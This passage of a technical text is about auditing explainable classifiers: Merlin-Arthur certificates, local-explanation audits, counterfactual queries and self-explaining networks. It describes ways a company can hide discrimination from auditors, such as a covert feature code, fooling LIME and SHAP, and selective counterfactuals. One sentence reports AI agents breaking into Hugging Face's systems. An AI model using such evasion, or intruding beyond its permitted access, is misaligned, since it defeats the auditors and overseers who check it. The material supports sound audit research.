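Wäldchen and colleagues set the same task for a Merlin-Arthur classifier. Merlin sends Arthur a single feature from each person's record, and Arthur has to accept the men and reject the women. To hide the discrimination, the company adds to Merlin's loss a penalty for selecting "sex". The table shows the results for different penalties (β) and different weights on soundness in Arthur's training (γ).

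| γ | β | What Merlin sends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | "sex" | Arthur discriminates openly |
| 0 | 3.5 | "education" for men, "working hours" for women | Arthur discriminates in secret |
| 0.67 | 3.5 | "sex" | Arthur discriminates openly |
| 0.67 | 10 | other features | Arthur is right about only 45% of people |

In the second row, Merlin tells Arthur the applicant's sex through his choice of feature, sending education for men and working hours for women. Someone reading these explanations would think that the company accepts men for their education and rejects women for their working hours. Morgana can fool Arthur by sending a woman's education, which he takes to mean that the applicant is a man. Once Arthur's training rewards soundness, the code stops working, and Merlin sends "sex" despite the penalty of 3.5. With a penalty of 10, he hides it, and Arthur's accuracy falls sharply.

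Wäldchen and colleagues describe 45% as close to chance and conclude that the discrimination has stopped. This seems too strong, because Arthur can also answer "don't know". They kept only versions with a soundness of at least 90%. If their Morgana found every set of features that could mislead Arthur, he named the wrong sex for at most 10% of people, so he was right at least 82% of the time when he named one. A company that hired only the people he accepts could still hire mostly men. But the features he relied on would then probably differ between men and women, and an auditor could look for them in the certificates.

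### The auditor's own Morgana

Wäldchen and colleagues propose that regulators could require companies to use classifiers with high completeness and soundness, for example in hiring. The auditor would treat the company's past decisions as the correct answers. Wäldchen points out that completeness is then perfect by definition, because Arthur made those decisions from Merlin's features. The auditor only has to test soundness, by having her own Morgana look for features of each past applicant that make Arthur give the opposite decision.

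With a completeness error of 0 and as many acceptances as rejections, the lower bound on precision simplifies to 1/(1 + κ·s/α), where s is the soundness error. If Merlin can send only one of the 11 features in the Census experiment, the auditor can try every feature on every applicant. Then α is at least 1 and κ is at most 11, so she needs no assumptions about either. A soundness error of 1% guarantees a precision of at least 0.90. At 10%, the highest soundness error allowed in the experiment, the bound is 0.48 and no longer rules out uninformative features.

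With larger certificates she can't try every set of features, so the soundness error she measures depends on how good her search is. Suppose some set of features would reverse Arthur's decision for 20% of applicants, and her Morgana finds such a set for one in 20 of them. She then measures a soundness error of 1%. If κ is 10 and she assumes her Morgana is as good as the company's Merlin, she calculates a precision of at least 0.91. But if the sets she misses are ones that Merlin uses, α is 0.05 and the bound drops to 0.33.

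The auditor can prove that Arthur is unsound but not that Arthur is sound. The company also has an advantage over the auditor because it can spend months training Merlin on its own data.

The auditor can reduce this advantage by giving her Morgana the certificates from past decisions, and also by asking for Merlin. If Merlin is an optimiser, she can make him search for evidence for the opposite decision. An optimiser that follows gradients also needs Arthur's weights, and she has to know that the company uses these weights. A published commitment to the weights, as in *ExpProof*, would help with that.

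### Features that stand in for sex

The first experiment left out "marital status" and "relationship" because they correlate strongly with sex. When Wäldchen and colleagues put them back, with soundness required and a penalty of 10, Merlin and Arthur reached 71% without sending "sex". They did this mostly through "relationship", whose values include "husband" and "wife".

Morgana can't exploit the feature "husband", because hardly any woman's record contains it. The certificate is informative, as the theory predicts, and the classifier passes the audit. The auditor gets a list of accepted applicants with the explanation "relationship: husband" and has to judge whether that is discrimination. Wäldchen and colleagues leave that question to society.

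If the auditor knows the applicants' sex, she can calculate the share of men among those with each certificate. But that share doesn't establish whether the employer discriminates, because working hours also correlate with sex and an employer may have a legitimate interest in them. Wäldchen adds that a certificate doesn't show whether a feature causes the class or merely correlates with it.

### When the auditor sees only decisions and explanations

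An auditor may not be able to run Arthur. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study an auditor who has a random sample of cases, each with its decision and explanation. The auditor could be a group of rejected applicants who pool their letters. Each explanation consists of a region around the input and a simple rule that should predict the model's decisions there. A set of features fits this format if the region contains every input with the same values for those features and the rule predicts the same decision for all of them.

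To test an explanation, the auditor needs other cases that match it. The code with education and working hours would be easy to catch, because the explanation "education: Bachelor's degree" covers everyone with that degree, and she would soon find women who have it and were rejected. Longer explanations cover fewer people. If an explanation names five features, and one applicant in ten matches each of them independently, it covers one applicant in 100,000. To see 100 matching cases, she would have to collect about ten million.

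Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call the smallest share of the population that any explanation covers the locality, λ. They prove that the number of cases an auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ:

- **Enough cases:** The auditor splits her cases into two halves and uses the second half to test the explanations in the first. This works for any classifier once she has enough cases, and the number she needs is proportional to 1/λ, apart from logarithmic factors.
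- **Too few cases:** With far fewer than 1/λ cases, there is always some classifier with explanations for which her estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. The proof constructs classifiers for which a handful of cases from a region reveals nothing about how often the rule fails there.

They also argue that λ is often tiny. In their example, the data lie on three concentric spheres of almost equal radius, with the middle sphere in one class and the other two in another. The explanation for a point on the outer sphere is a ball around it with a straight boundary inside. In a large ball, the spheres curve too much for a straight boundary to separate the classes. So either the boundary misclassifies at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of all the data, where d is the number of features. For d = 50 and a tolerance of 0.01, the auditor could need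 more than 10^18 cases.

A successful audit wouldn't prove that the explanations are good. A region that contains only the input always has a correct rule, but that rule explains nothing. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that a model is trustworthy, and that auditors need more access to it.

An auditor who is allowed to submit made-up cases can use the sampling test from earlier without waiting for real applicants who match. But a company may be able to recognise them. Wäldchen and colleagues describe an attack on LIME and SHAP that relies on this kind of recognition. Both tools test a model on random inputs unlike real data, so a manipulated classifier can make unbiased decisions on those inputs and keep discriminating on real ones.

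An auditor who suspects a particular feature can test it without any explanations. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) describes a baseline in which she submits pairs of cases that differ only in that feature and looks for different decisions. If the feature changes the decision for 1% of pairs, 299 random pairs give her a 95% chance of finding one. Testing "sex" this way should immediately catch the code with education and working hours, since changing "sex" alone changes which feature Merlin sends, but it can't catch a model that uses only "relationship".

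Explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs if the company is honest. For a linear classifier, Yadav and colleagues need only one query, which returns the closest input with a different decision. The difference between that input and the original is proportional to the model's weights, so a feature matters exactly when its value changed. Other types of explanation help less. Anchors give no advantage in the worst case, though they reduced the number of queries considerably in experiments. If the explanation is the path through a decision tree, the worst-case number of queries grows in proportion to the number of tests in the tree.

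A dishonest company can defeat the one-query audit without giving a false counterfactual. Suppose a model's score is 3a + 4b, where a is a forbidden feature, and an applicant is 5 points short. The closest change that works raises a by 0.6 and b by 0.8, a distance of 1. The company can instead report that raising b alone by 1.25 would be enough. The auditor can confirm this with one query, but that query doesn't show that a closer change exists.

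An auditor may not test a feature that an explanation leaves out. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies a language model that reports how much each part of its input influenced its answer, and a verifier who can test only some of these claims by changing the input. It mainly examines when honesty remains the model's best strategy, given that the report can affect what the verifier checks. An auditor who tests only the features named in explanations would never test "sex" if the company left it out, so she should save some queries for features that no explanation mentions.

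How useful access is depends on what the auditor wants to find out. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small networks to act as auditors and varied their access, number of queries and size. When the task was to estimate the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, more queries and larger auditor networks helped more than access did. In another task, the developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had submitted. Access to the model's hidden layers, especially those closest to the input, was decisive in that task. Both experiments used small classifiers that Goyal and colleagues trained, so the results may not carry over to large commercial models.

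Auditors often get much less. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators had to stick to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved.

### Networks that output their own sufficient reason

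A company could also train a network to explain itself. Bassan and colleagues call their method sufficient subset training. The network has two outputs, a class and a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the features with a value of at least 0.5 form the explanation. During training, each input goes through the network twice:

1. The first pass produces the class and the set of features.
2. The second pass keeps the features in the set and changes the others. The new values can be a fixed baseline, random draws, or the result of an adversarial attack.

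The training loss has three parts. The first rewards the correct class, the second penalises any change of class between the two passes, and the third penalises large sets.

The table compares the image results with those of Anchor on ordinary networks trained on the same data. Here a set "holds" if an attack that changes each pixel outside the set by at most 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1, fails to change the class.

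| Dataset | Self-explaining: pixels in the set | Self-explaining: sets that hold | Anchor: pixels in the set | Anchor: sets that hold | Accuracy change from self-explaining training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.4% | 99.3% | 9.0% | 97.5% | +0.15 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.0% | 90.4% | 20.9% | 86.5% | −1.96 points |
| ImageNet | 0.5% | 80.9% | 20.3% | 88.9% | −4.7 points |

The self-explaining network produces its set almost instantly, while Anchor took about two minutes per picture on ImageNet. However, training the network takes about four times as long as usual on ImageNet and almost seven times as long on CIFAR-10.

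These percentages come from an attack with ten steps, so some of the sets that passed may fail against a stronger attack. An exact check with a solver might be feasible for the MNIST network, which has only 192 ReLU units, fewer than the collision-avoidance networks for which Marabou has produced proofs. The company would need just one proof per decision, because the network has already produced the set. For ImageNet, Bassan and colleagues used ResNet-50, which is far larger.

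A set containing 1.4% of an MNIST image has only about 11 pixels. An auditor should also run the same attack with no pixels fixed, because it may fail to change the prediction even then.

Allowing larger changes makes the task much harder, and strict sufficiency allows any change. When Bassan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 0.5, the sets contained 32% of the pixels, only 68% of the sets were sufficient, and accuracy fell by 14 points.

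The result also depends on how the test fills in the other features. On MNIST, 99% of the sets from training with attacks hold against an attack, but only 12% hold when the other pixels are set to black. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes the general problem that different tests of whether an explanation matches a model can disagree about the same explanation. An auditor should therefore choose the test before the company trains its network. Otherwise, the company could choose a test that its network passes.

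### Four ways to supply an explanation

The table compares the options from the auditor's point of view. In the first two rows, the company has already found a set of features, for example by deletion.

| Method | Exact claim | Who computes what | Untested assumptions | Existing model or replacement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver check of a fixed model | No allowed change to the other features alters this model's output | The auditor runs the solver on the weights | The solver has no bugs, rounding doesn't matter, and the company uses these weights | Explains an existing model |
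| Solver proof | The same | The company runs the solver and sends the proof, and the auditor checks it | The proof checker is correct, the solver simplified the problem correctly before recording the proof, rounding doesn't matter, and the company uses these weights | Explains an existing model |
| Self-explaining training | For a measured share of test inputs, an attack on the other features didn't change the output | The company trains the network, which outputs the set with each decision, and the auditor repeats the attack | A stronger attack wouldn't succeed much more often, and the changes it may make are the ones that matter | Replaces the model |
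| Merlin-Arthur classifier | On average, inputs that contain the selected features belong to the same class with at least a certain probability | The company trains all three players, Merlin selects the features, and the auditor searches with her own Morgana | κ is small, her Morgana is about as good as Merlin, and the test data resemble future inputs | Replaces the model |

If a model rejected someone last year, only the first two methods can explain that model's decision. Both require the auditor to have the weights, or the company to prove its claim without revealing them. The other two can explain only the new network's decisions.
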